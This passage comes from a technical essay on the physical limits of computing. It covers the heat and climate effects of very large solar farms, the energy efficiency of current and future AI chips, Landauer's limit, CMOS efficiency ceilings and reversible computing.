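| All land | 6–8 W/m² | about 2 °C | 5–6 °C |
| Whole surface of Earth | 4–11 W/m² | 1–3 °C | 3–8 °C |

People could probably accept the first case without any offset, especially if the electricity replaced fossil fuels. The second would add about as much warming as humanity has caused so far, and the last two would be intolerable unless something else reflected the extra heat.

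In the large cases, generating the same electricity without sunlight would warm the planet much more. Even if generation wasted no energy, 28,000 TW would add 55 W/m² and warm the surface by about 15 °C before any feedbacks. In the desert cases, solar power has only a small advantage over beamed power because the dark panels would cover some of the most reflective ground on Earth.

Leaving out Antarctica and Greenland would substantially reduce the extra heat in the all-land case. Covering ice would cause roughly a quarter of that heat, even though ice receives only about 7% of the sunlight that falls on land. In 2020, Shulman judged that panels are about as reflective as Earth on average, and that only bright places such as ice and snow would need offsets. The averages are close, since the surface as a whole reflects about 13% of the light that reaches it. But 94,000 TW of sunlight reaches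 the surface, so a difference in reflectivity of even a few percentage points over the whole planet would add more heat than a doubling of carbon dioxide.

The last row is the least reliable because a formula for surface albedo can't include changes in cloud cover. Covering the sea would cut off most of the evaporation that feeds clouds and rain, and clouds account for nearly half of the light that Earth reflects.

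### Simulated solar farms in the Sahara

Climate models can capture some of these effects on a smaller scale, and researchers have mostly modeled the Sahara. Li, Kalnay and colleagues (2018), in *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara*, used a model in which vegetation responds to the weather. Dark panels heat the desert, which lowers the air pressure and draws in moist air from the ocean. The air rises and drops its water as rain. Plants then spread, and because they are darker than sand, the ground absorbs still more sunlight. According to Lu and Smith, in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, this loop starts when panels cover about 20% of the desert.

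Lu and Smith were describing the background to their own study, *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (2021), whose model also includes the oceans.

| Share of the Sahara covered | Local warming | Global warming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 °C | 0.16 °C |
| 50% | 2.5 °C | 0.39 °C |

Twenty per cent of the Sahara is about 1.8 million km², slightly more than 1% of the world's land. The albedo formula, with feedbacks, gives warming of 0.12–0.14 °C and 0.30–0.36 °C for these two areas. The close agreement is partly luck, because the formula doesn't include the effect of plants spreading over the sand.

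In the model, rainfall changed more than one would expect from the global average temperature. The tropical rain belt moved north, and the Amazon lost roughly as much rain as the Sahara gained, which brought drought and damaged the forest. The Arctic lost sea ice, and tropical cyclones became more frequent. Lu and Smith see some support for these results in evidence from about 6,000 years ago, when the Sahara was wetter and greener, because it fits the pattern in their model. But the model leaves out Saharan dust, which fertilises both the Amazon and the Atlantic, so they think a greener, less dusty Sahara could have even larger effects than they found.

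Very large solar farms would also change how much sunlight other farms receive. Long, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential*, found that extra cloud caused by Saharan farms would reduce solar output in North Africa itself, southern Europe, India and eastern China. Output would rise in Scandinavia, South Africa and much of the Americas. In distant regions, seasonal output changed by up to about 5% in either direction. pv magazine's *Covering Sahara desert with solar plants may increase cloud cover* (2024) gives the results by size of farm. At 5% coverage the effects were limited and stayed around North Africa and the Sahel, at 20% they reached southern Europe, and at 50% they extended to Australia. A 5% loss would matter to a country that had invested in solar panels, but it is small compared with the tenfold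 uncertainty in the ceiling.

*Impact of solar panels on global climate* (2016) describes an earlier simulation in which panels cooled the deserts they covered by carrying energy away as electricity, and cities warmed where people used that electricity. Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015) reports nearly 2 °C of cooling in the deserts and more than 1 °C of warming in urban areas, with only a small change in the global average.

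The two results are compatible. A desert covered in panels absorbs more sunlight but exports some of the energy as electricity, so it cools if the panels' efficiency is greater than the drop in albedo. Panels with 22% efficiency would cool the desert if they lowered its albedo by 0.10 and warm it if they lowered it by 0.30. The planet warms in both cases, because the exported electricity turns into heat elsewhere.

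Measurements at real solar farms, where the drop in albedo is small, mostly show cooling. Xu and colleagues found that the land surface was 0.5 °C cooler by day and 0.2 °C cooler at night, although a California field study they cite recorded air up to 3 °C warmer. Local cooling therefore doesn't prove that a solar farm is harmless to the climate. Most of the cooling would also disappear if the computers were beside the panels, as they probably would be.

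### Reflecting the extra heat

People could offset dark panels by making other ground brighter. Cowern and Ahn assume that panels lower the albedo by 0.3. Even a perfect mirror on perfectly black ground raises it by only 1, so under the same sunlight the mirrors would need at least three-tenths of the panels' area. Their suggestion that the white area could be roughly a tenth of the panel area if the panels were 50% efficient therefore looks too optimistic. Painting scrubland white might raise its albedo from 0.2 to 0.8, so the 10% case would need 6–7.5 million km² of white ground, nearly the size of Australia at the upper end.

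*Active Amplification of the Terrestrial Albedo to Mitigate Climate Change* warns that brighter ground may reduce evaporation and rising air, and therefore cloud and rain. Fewer clouds would let in more sunlight and undo part of the cooling. The paper cites simulations in which modestly brightening land in the temperate United States caused cooling without significantly changing rainfall, while land conversion in the tropics made conditions warmer and drier.

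Covering all the land would leave no ground to whiten, so the offset would have to go on the sea or in the upper atmosphere. If the sea were covered too, only the upper atmosphere would be left.

The panels could reflect some of the sunlight themselves. About a fifth of the energy in sunlight is infrared that silicon can't convert, and an ordinary panel absorbs much of it as heat. Cowern and Ahn modelled a thin cell with a mirror behind it that sends 90% of this unusable light back out. Cells with larger band gaps, of 2–2.5 eV, leave more light unused and could reflect more than the ground beneath them, which would cool the planet. Cowern and Ahn call the idea speculative and their model simplified. Cells with such large gaps also generate less electricity per square metre. Multijunction panels would reflect less, because their lower layers absorb the infrared that a mirror would return.

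In the whole-surface case, nearly all the extra heat depends on details such as the panels' albedo. Raising the albedo from 0.05 to 0.10 would cut the extra heat from about 11 W/m² to 4, and an albedo of about 0.13 would eliminate it. Engineers have had little reason to make panels more reflective, because at today's scale reflecting light that a panel could convert only reduces its output.

Cowern and Ahn also propose generating electricity from the temperature difference between warm surface water and the cold deep ocean. At 6% efficiency, each watt of electricity would move about 16 watts of heat downwards. The cooling would be temporary because the deep ocean eventually returns the heat. They treat that return as negligible only over the period they modelled.

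### Is heat the limit?

The published summary of Shulman's 2024 interview describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around. This is right for an economy that runs on fusion or beamed power, because no invention can stop energy from turning into heat, and better chips help only if people don't respond by running more of them. It is less clearly right for solar power, where the extra heat comes from the colour of the panels. Engineers can change the colour, and if they succeeded in reducing the heat this way, sunlight and land would run out first.

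By contrast, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call computing on solar or wind power "thermodynamically safe" because it only redirects heat that the Sun already supplies, while fossil fuel and nuclear power add to the total. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) makes the same argument and calls it the strongest scientific reason to switch to solar energy. Neither work accounts for albedo. Their conclusion holds for panels on dark water, but panels on pale sand add nearly as much heat as they generate in electricity. Neither work covers how very large solar farms would affect rain.

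*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) is also hard to follow on how close the danger is. It describes Earth's present energy imbalance, 1.36 W/m², as "un-emitted waste heat" and calculates that this imbalance will bring critical warming within 6.5 years. The imbalance is mostly energy from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. Heat from all human energy use is about 3% as large, and AI produces a small share of that. Zhu and Zhu call AI's direct heat a minor factor for now, so their 6.5-year estimate concerns greenhouse warming and hardly depends on computing.

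Shulman gave no heat calculation to support his assumption that people might harvest 5–10% of incoming sunlight. That is far too much power to generate sustainably from non-solar sources. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) calculates that releasing heat equal to 7% of incoming sunlight would warm the planet by 7 °C, and 12% by 12 °C. The calculation holds albedo and the greenhouse effect constant, so feedbacks would probably make the warming much greater.

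Solar power could supply this range only if most of the panels float. Collecting 5% would take a little over two-fifths of the ocean with panels that are 30% efficient, before losses. Panels about as reflective as water would add almost no heat. Floating panels are therefore the safest option for the planet's temperature, but they depend on platforms nobody has built and would block sunlight from the most marine life.

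In describing his idea of heat quotas, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that most of Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, and that the quotas might be allocated by population, past economic contribution or some mix of the two. If the quotas limited energy use, a floating solar farm's full output would count against them even though it adds barely any heat. The farm would use almost no quota if the limit were instead on the change in the energy Earth absorbs and releases, but a desert farm's dark panels and all the energy a fusion plant produced would count.

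## How many operations can a joule buy with conventional chips?

### Chips on sale now

At the H100's rating of 1.4 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule, each operation uses about 0.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Nvidia has since released two more generations, Blackwell and Rubin. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that FP8 operations per watt rose about 47% from the H100's generation to Blackwell and nearly 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. Rubin therefore performs about 2.7 times as many FP8 operations per joule as the H100.

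Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Combining the rule with those gains gives approximate values for each format, in trillions (10^12) of operations per joule:

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 2.8 | no FP4 circuits |
| Blackwell (2024) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15 |

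These values are for dense arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every operation. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" ratings, which are twice as high because they include operations that the chip skips when half the numbers are zeros. Estimates based on a blog's percentages and a rule of thumb are less reliable than a specification sheet, but another comparison gives a similar result. Epoch AI says a Blackwell chip does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which Nvidia rated at 0.78 trillion FP16 operations per joule. That implies about 2.3 trillion for Blackwell, close to the 2.1 trillion in the table.

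Recent estimates of how long efficiency takes to double range from two to three years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years, which matches 40% a year. Epoch AI's newer overview keeps the 40% but gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. An older Epoch AI study found 3.0 years for chips used in machine learning. The 2.7-fold gain in the four years from the H100 to Rubin means doubling every 2.8 years, so the slower estimates look closer for a fixed number format. Progress was faster from 1946 to 2000, when efficiency doubled every 1.5 years, according to the history that opens *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

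Developers who move a model from FP16 on an H100 to FP4 on Rubin get about 11 times as many operations per joule. But the switch cuts the bits per number by three-quarters, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits.

### Rated and useful operations

A chip reaches its rating only when all its arithmetic circuits are busy, and they often have to wait for data. Moving data also takes far more energy than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that one FP16 operation in a modern chip takes about 0.15 pJ, while reading one bit from DRAM, the main memory beside the processor, takes about 5 pJ. Fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 pJ, as much energy as about 530 operations.

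Reading from memory takes less energy per operation when the chip uses each number it fetches more often. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip running a language model must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. If the chip serves a single user, it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. At 80 pJ per weight, the reading alone takes 40 pJ per operation, nearly 60 times the total energy per operation implied by the H100's rating. If the chip serves 100 users together, it uses each weight it reads for 200 operations, and the reading energy falls to 0.4 pJ per operation.

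Schreiber, at the AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that a chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads a prompt, while its memory speed limits how fast it writes the answer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil 2025) also accounts for the network between chips and the delays in each step, and models the trade-off between the cost of a token and how fast one user receives tokens. An operator who wants very fast answers must accept fewer operations per joule.

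A chip's rated FLOP/s can be a poor guide to how much useful work it does. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and rated FLOP/s as the H100, but its larger and faster memory lets it run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to the investment firm Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Rated operations per joule rose only threefold, even with the move from FP8 to FP4, so if the claim is right, the other factor of 17 came from better memory, networking and software. The claim calls for caution because it gives a maximum, on a test Nvidia chose, but other evidence also suggests that useful output is growing faster than rated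 operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of its research, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the AI chips, according to Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Cooling takes some of the rest, but the loss factor of one half for solar power already includes it. Ordinary processors, network switches and power converters take the remainder, so perhaps 60% of the power that reaches the computers gets to the AI chips. Training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the chips' rated speed. Multiplying 60% by 40%, the middle of that range, leaves about a quarter of the rated operations per joule, or 3.4 × 10^11 FP16/J for the H100. This assumes well-run training, and a chatbot tuned for quick replies would get fewer operations per joule.

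### Landauer's limit

Better engineering can recover much of that loss. It can't remove the heat that a computer must release when it discards information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum in 1961 from the entropy of the computer's data, which measures how uncertain its state is. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, write it as:

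> S = −k Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible state and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T this takes a quantity of heat equal to kT ln 2. At 300 K, or 27 °C:

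> 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J

One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Ho and colleagues give the minimum energy per erasure as 4 × 10^-21 J, which is kT without the factor of ln 2, but their ranges are too wide for the error to matter.

Ordinary logic also loses information without resetting anything. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two random inputs hold 2 bits of information, but the output holds only 0.81 bits because it is 0 three-quarters of the time. If the gate doesn't keep its inputs, it loses the other 1.19 bits and must release at least 1.19 × kT ln 2, or 0.82 kT, of heat.

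People often shorten the limit to "kT ln 2 per operation", which DeBenedictis and colleagues consider misleading because the loss depends on the data. They analysed an artificial synapse, a memory cell that learns from its inputs. It receives an input it could learn from in one step out of a hundred, and only one in a hundred of those inputs differs from what it already stores. The minimum heat per step is then 0.0006 kT, over a thousand times less than kT ln 2. An operation that loses no information has no minimum heat, and reversible computing would exploit this.

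### How many bits does a FLOP erase?

Forethought converts Landauer's limit into FLOP/J by assuming that each 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, this gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

Ten bits is too low for a circuit made of ordinary gates, because the gates also discard information during the calculation. Ho and colleagues describe a multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers that has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). With random inputs, an AND gate or a full adder loses about 1.2 bits and a half adder loses half a bit, so one multiplication loses about 31 bits. The same layout for 8-bit whole numbers needs 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, and loses about 137 bits. An FP8 multiplier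 should lose an amount between these two, because part of each number is an exponent, which the chip adds instead of multiplying. To lose only 10 bits, a circuit would have to avoid most of its internal erasures, which would make it partly reversible.

Reliable operation takes much more energy. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and the chance that random thermal motion carries the bit over a barrier of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For a barrier at Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, this chance is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Holding errors to one a second would take a barrier of 44 kT, or 64 times Landauer's limit, and holding them to one a year would take 61 kT, or 88 times the limit. Ho and colleagues similarly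 allow 10 to 100 times the limit for reliable storage. AI models can tolerate some errors in their arithmetic, which might justify the lower end of that range, but a wrong memory address can crash a program.

With 31 to 137 erased bits and a reliability factor of 10 to 100, the limit for conventional logic falls from Forethought's 3 × 10^19 to between 2.5 × 10^16 and 1.1 × 10^18 FP8/J. Forethought expects chips to improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching Landauer's limit. After these corrections, the possible gain over Rubin is three and a half to five orders of magnitude, without counting the energy needed to send signals along wires.

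### A ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues include the wires. Theirs is the main published estimate of how efficient CMOS chips could become, and Forethought relies on it for the gain of about two orders of magnitude that it expects within current technology. CMOS is the transistor technology of nearly all present chips. By their definition, a CMOS chip works digitally, stores data as electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic and turns the energy in its transistors and wires into heat whenever they switch. The energy of one 4-bit operation is then:

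> E = Q × N + C × L × N × V^2

Q is the energy of one transistor switch and N is the number of switches. The second term is the energy needed to charge and discharge the wires, with one wire for each switch. C is the capacitance per metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the length of each wire and V is the voltage.

The estimate of Q starts from Landauer's limit and adds the allowance for reliability. Earlier studies put the minimum between 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 J per switch, and this estimate raises the upper end to 10^-18 J.

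To estimate N, the number of transistor switches per operation, they start with the transistors in the 4-bit multiplier. It has 368, counting 6 for each AND gate, 28 for each full adder and 12 for each half adder. They round this down to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole can share parts. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch at each tick, so their lower value for N is 30. Their upper value is 3,000, for a chip in which every transistor switches and control circuits multiply the count by ten. They check that factor of ten against the H100. Dividing its 80 billion transistors by the operations it completes per tick gives 148,000 transistors per FP16 operation. If at least a third of these work on FP16, the count is at least about 49,000, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier should need.

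Chip wires had a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre in both 2007 and 2022. Better insulation could reduce this by a factor of four at most, but Ho and colleagues allow a factor of ten to be generous. Wires can also become shorter if transistors shrink. In current chips, a wire is about five times as long as the gate pitch, the spacing between neighbouring transistors. The most advanced factories have a gate pitch of 48 nanometres (nm), and the industry's roadmap projects 38 nm by 2037. For the lower end of the range, Ho and colleagues use 2.5 nm, which is about ten atoms across.

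Lowering the voltage helps most, because the energy in the wires depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy saved. In circuit studies, energy per operation is lowest near 0.2 volts, but other researchers think a practical chip needs at least 0.5 volts. Ho and colleagues use 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

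| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches and wires per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The equation has no term for leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. Older transistors leaked about 10 billionths of an amp each, and 80 billion of them at 0.65 volts would waste 520 watts, most of what an H100 draws. Newer designs wrap the gate around the channel on several sides and leak about 50,000 times less. At 0.1 volts, even today's leakage would waste only about a thousandth of a watt across the chip. A chip that performed 10^14 operations per second at 10^16 FLOP/J would use at least ten times as much power for switching. Ho and colleagues add that leakage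 stays small by comparison only if the voltage is high enough. Circuits run more slowly at low voltage, so the transistors leak for longer during each operation.

The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 5 × 10^-17 J per FLOP for the transistors and nearly the same for the wires, which together give 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The transistors alone would allow between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J, and the wires alone between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. The paper's table lists the last value as 1.3 × 10^18, apparently a misprint, since its section on leakage uses 10^19.

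To combine the ranges, Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each quantity and calculates the result. They treated every factor of ten within a range as equally likely. They also correlated some quantities, because shorter wires might, for example, have more capacitance per metre. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 FP4/J, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. This is lower than the 9 × 10^15 calculated from the middle values because an unfavourable draw for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make an operation use much more energy.

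The spread comes from the ranges Ho and colleagues chose, not from measurements, and they call the work a first pass. The model covers only the arithmetic unit and its short wires. At the ceiling, a 16-bit operation would use about 3.4 femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule), so reading one 16-bit number from today's DRAM would take as much energy as 23,000 operations. Memory would have to improve about as much as arithmetic, or chips would have to reuse each number far more often, before a real system came near 4.7 × 10^15.

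Buyers now have little reason to pay for such efficiency. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. Chips that ran at a much lower voltage would be slower, so a buyer would need more of them. Slow, efficient chips would make more sense if machines made chips very cheaply and energy became the scarce input.

### Comparing number formats

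The ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule is about 3,400 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12, but much of that difference comes from lower precision, since the first number is for 4-bit operations and the second for 16-bit. Ho and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, as the number of gates in a simple multiplier does. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10^14 FP16/J, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They give even odds that progress will stop before that point. In their summary for Epoch AI, they estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

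Rubin is 2.7 times as energy-efficient as the H100, which leaves a factor of 77 of the original 207. Measured in doublings, chip designers have achieved a little under a fifth of the 207-fold improvement.

In FP4, Rubin's 1.5 × 10^13 FP4/J is about 310 times below the ceiling, compared with 77 times in 16-bit arithmetic. The gap is larger in FP4 because chips on sale gain only a factor of four in going from 16 bits to 4, while the square rule predicts 16. Shorter numbers allow a much smaller multiplier, but they reduce the data that the chip moves only in proportion to their length, and they hardly affect its control circuits. If efficiency kept doubling every 2 to 2.8 years, a 77-fold gain would take 13 to 18 years and a 310-fold gain would take 17 to 23.

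Forethought gives today's efficiency as about 10^13 FLOP/J without specifying a number format. That matches Blackwell in FP4, but Forethought's limit is for 8-bit operations, and Blackwell reaches only 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP8. This mismatch of about a factor of two hardly matters when the gap is a factor of millions, but it would matter for a gap of tens or hundreds, such as the one between Rubin and the CMOS ceiling.

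### A much lower estimate

Michael Frank, who then led research on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argued in a 2023 talk that conventional CMOS had little room left to improve. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) estimates that the low-level efficiency of CMOS is within about a factor of ten of its limit. On the industry's roadmap, the energy of a logic signal falls by about a factor of two and levels off near 0.2 fJ around 2030. Frank and Edwards think designers might gain another factor of four before thermal noise makes the circuits unreliable. Frank has some interest in the conclusion because his field offers the alternative, but the roadmap comes from the industry.

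Most of his disagreement with Ho and colleagues is about how small circuits can get. Frank and Edwards consider a whole logic gate, whose signal must charge its own transistors, the wires, the inputs of the gates that follow and the stray capacitance around them. They estimate that these overheads multiply the energy of a bare transistor by 30 to 40, and that one switching event at 0.245 volts takes about 0.04 fJ. The middle of Ho and colleagues' voltage range is also 0.245 volts, but their middle values give only 0.00036 fJ for a transistor and its wire, about a hundredth as much. Frank and Edwards's figure implies a capacitance equal to that of about 3,300 nm of present-day chip wire. Ho and colleagues assume about 50 nm of wire in the middle case, with a third of today's capacitance per metre. Ho and colleagues' estimate therefore depends on transistors far smaller than any on the roadmap.

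The two estimates also measure different things. Frank and Edwards's factor of ten applies to a logic gate, and a chip can improve even if its gates don't. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red and Frontier, which led the world supercomputer ranking in 1997 and 2022. Frontier performed about 42,000 times as many operations per joule. Better devices multiplied efficiency by 200, and better design multiplied it by a further 208. Design must also have contributed to the 2.7-fold rise in efficiency in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, because the roadmap expects a smaller gain from devices in the fifteen years to 2037.

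Better chip design can raise efficiency only so far. The H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per FP16 operation as a bare multiplier would. If designers removed all of that overhead and devices became ten times as efficient, the total gain would be a hundredfold, half of Ho and colleagues' central estimate for FP16. They couldn't remove all of it, though, because a chip needs some control logic and somewhere to store data.

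Frank and Edwards also compare the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic with the energy the brain uses each time a synapse fires, which they put very roughly at 29 fJ. At 29 fJ per operation, a joule would allow 3.5 × 10^13 FP8 operations. Their starting point for the H100 is 253 fJ per FP8 operation, but the power and speed they give work out at 177 fJ. They also use the chip's sparse speed rating, and the dense rating gives 354 fJ. A tenfold improvement on the dense value would allow 2.8 × 10^13 FP8/J, so the errors change the result little.

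| Estimate of the ceiling | FLOP/J | Format | Multiple of Rubin in that format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and Edwards, ten times the H100 | 2.8 × 10^13 | FP8 | 4 |
| Ho and colleagues, converted | 2.9 × 10^14 | FP16 | 77 |
| Ho and colleagues, as published | 4.7 × 10^15 | FP4 | 310 |
| Landauer's limit with ordinary gates and reliable switching | 2.5 × 10^16 to 1.1 × 10^18 | FP8 | 3,000 to 150,000 |
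| Forethought, 10 erased bits | 3 × 10^19 | FP8 | 4 million |

Only Landauer's limit, 2.9 × 10^-21 J per erased bit, is a physical bound. Every row of the table is an engineering bound, even if the only judgement it involves is how many bits an operation erases.

DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues wrote in 2016 that computers used 100 to 10,000 times the theoretical minimum energy, whereas the multiple in Forethought's row is in the millions. The figures differ because the 2016 estimate is for a single logic operation and Forethought's is for a whole FLOP, which requires a present-day chip to perform thousands of logic operations and send many signals along long wires.

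The next few chip generations should show whether the lowest ceiling is right. At the recent pace, chips would reach 2.8 × 10^13 FP8/J in four to five years, around the time that Frank and Edwards expect the roadmap to end. If efficiency in a fixed format keeps doubling after that, either the devices can improve further than Frank and Edwards think or designers are still finding savings elsewhere in the chip.

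## Could reversible computing remove the energy limit?

The limits on FLOP/J given so far apply to chips that discard information and turn their signals' energy into heat at every step. A reversible computer would keep the information and reuse most of the energy, so Landauer's limit would not determine how much energy it uses.

### Gates that lose nothing

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why only operations that discard information must release this heat. The laws of physics never merge two different states of an isolated system into one, so a discarded bit has to go somewhere, such as into the random motion of molecules.

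The table compares an AND gate, which loses information, with a controlled-NOT gate, which doesn't. The controlled-NOT gate always leaves A unchanged, and it flips B if A is 1.

| Inputs A, B | AND | Controlled-NOT |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |

When an AND gate outputs 0, any of three inputs could have produced it. The controlled-NOT gate gives a different output for each input, so passing the output through the gate again recovers the original bits. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?*, a reversible circuit needs as many outputs as inputs, matched one to one.

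Three-input Toffoli gates can perform any calculation, unlike controlled-NOT gates alone. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit only if the first two, A and B, are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes A AND B, while A and B stay unchanged. However, every gate leaves extra bits behind, and these accumulate.

### Running the calculation backwards

Landauer thought these leftovers would fill a computer's memory and make it useless, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing anything. The computer runs the calculation forwards, recording each step, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the records to blanks and leaves only the input and the answer.

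Bennett's method works for any computation and can greatly reduce the number of erased bits. A language model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations to choose one token, but a token from a vocabulary of 130,000 holds only 17 bits. If the computer reversed everything else, it would eventually have to erase only those 17 bits.

The 1973 method takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary calculation and needs memory for a record of every one. In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade steps against memory. Quanta Magazine describes this result as saving time for slightly more memory, but it can also save a great deal of memory for more time. The computer clears early records while the calculation is still under way and recomputes them when it needs them again. For a calculation with 1,024 stages, his scheme allows these choices, among others:

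| Saved stages held at once | Stages run in total | Multiple of the ordinary calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 |
| 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 59,049 | 58 |

Each stage uses some energy, so a reversible chip saves energy overall only if it cuts the energy per step by more than the multiple in the last column.

### Slower switches

Reversible gates save little if the circuits that implement them waste energy. A chip stores a bit as charge on a small capacitance C at voltage V. An ordinary chip charges this capacitance by connecting it suddenly to the full voltage, and later drains it to ground. Each switch turns ½CV² into heat, whether or not the gate lost information.

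Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage across the transistor's resistance R stays small. If charging takes a time t much longer than RC, the loss is:

> loss = CV² × RC/t

An adiabatic chip charges a wire by raising the supply voltage gradually, and doubling the time this takes halves the energy lost. The supply voltage later falls just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the supply for reuse. The supply must first match the voltage already on the wire, so adiabatic chips need reversible logic, which retains enough information to determine the wire's value.

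The table shows what happens if each device runs 100 times slower and the operator keeps either the total computing or the total power the same.

| | Same computing | Same power |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Power per device | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Number of devices | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Total power | 1/100 | unchanged |
| Total operations per second | unchanged | 100 times |

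The last column applies to a planet with a fixed supply of sunlight, where the number of devices grows as the square of the gain. Quanta Magazine notes that AI suits slow chips because many processors can share the work. But steps that must happen one after another would take 100 times as long, so each AI system would respond more slowly even as the number of systems grew.

Slowing the circuit eventually stops saving energy, because transistors have longer to leak during each operation. The total loss is lowest when leakage equals the switching loss. In a forum comment, Michael Frank, posting as mikepfrank, put the largest possible saving at about the square root of the ratio of a transistor's conductance when on to its conductance when off. A ratio of a million would allow a very roughly thousandfold saving.

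Frank and Edwards modelled adiabatic logic built from the devices on the industry's roadmap. In their preliminary results, it uses about 405 times less energy than conventional logic when both run at 0.245 volts. They also report that it uses 2,400 times less energy than standard chips at the end of the roadmap, but a factor of six comes from the lower voltage, which conventional chips could use too.

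Even the 405-fold saving wouldn't bring energy loss below Landauer's limit. Frank and Edwards give about 0.04 fJ for a conventional switching event at that voltage, so the adiabatic version would lose about 10^-19 J, or 34 times the limit of kT ln 2. On these figures, the benefit for the foreseeable future comes from reusing signal energy, and losses stay well above the minimum for erasure.

### Chip area in place of power

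Frank and Edwards get their largest energy savings when a chip releases only about 0.01 watts of heat per square centimetre. An H100 releases roughly 86. Using the same power in the slow reversible chips would take about 8,600 times the chip area.

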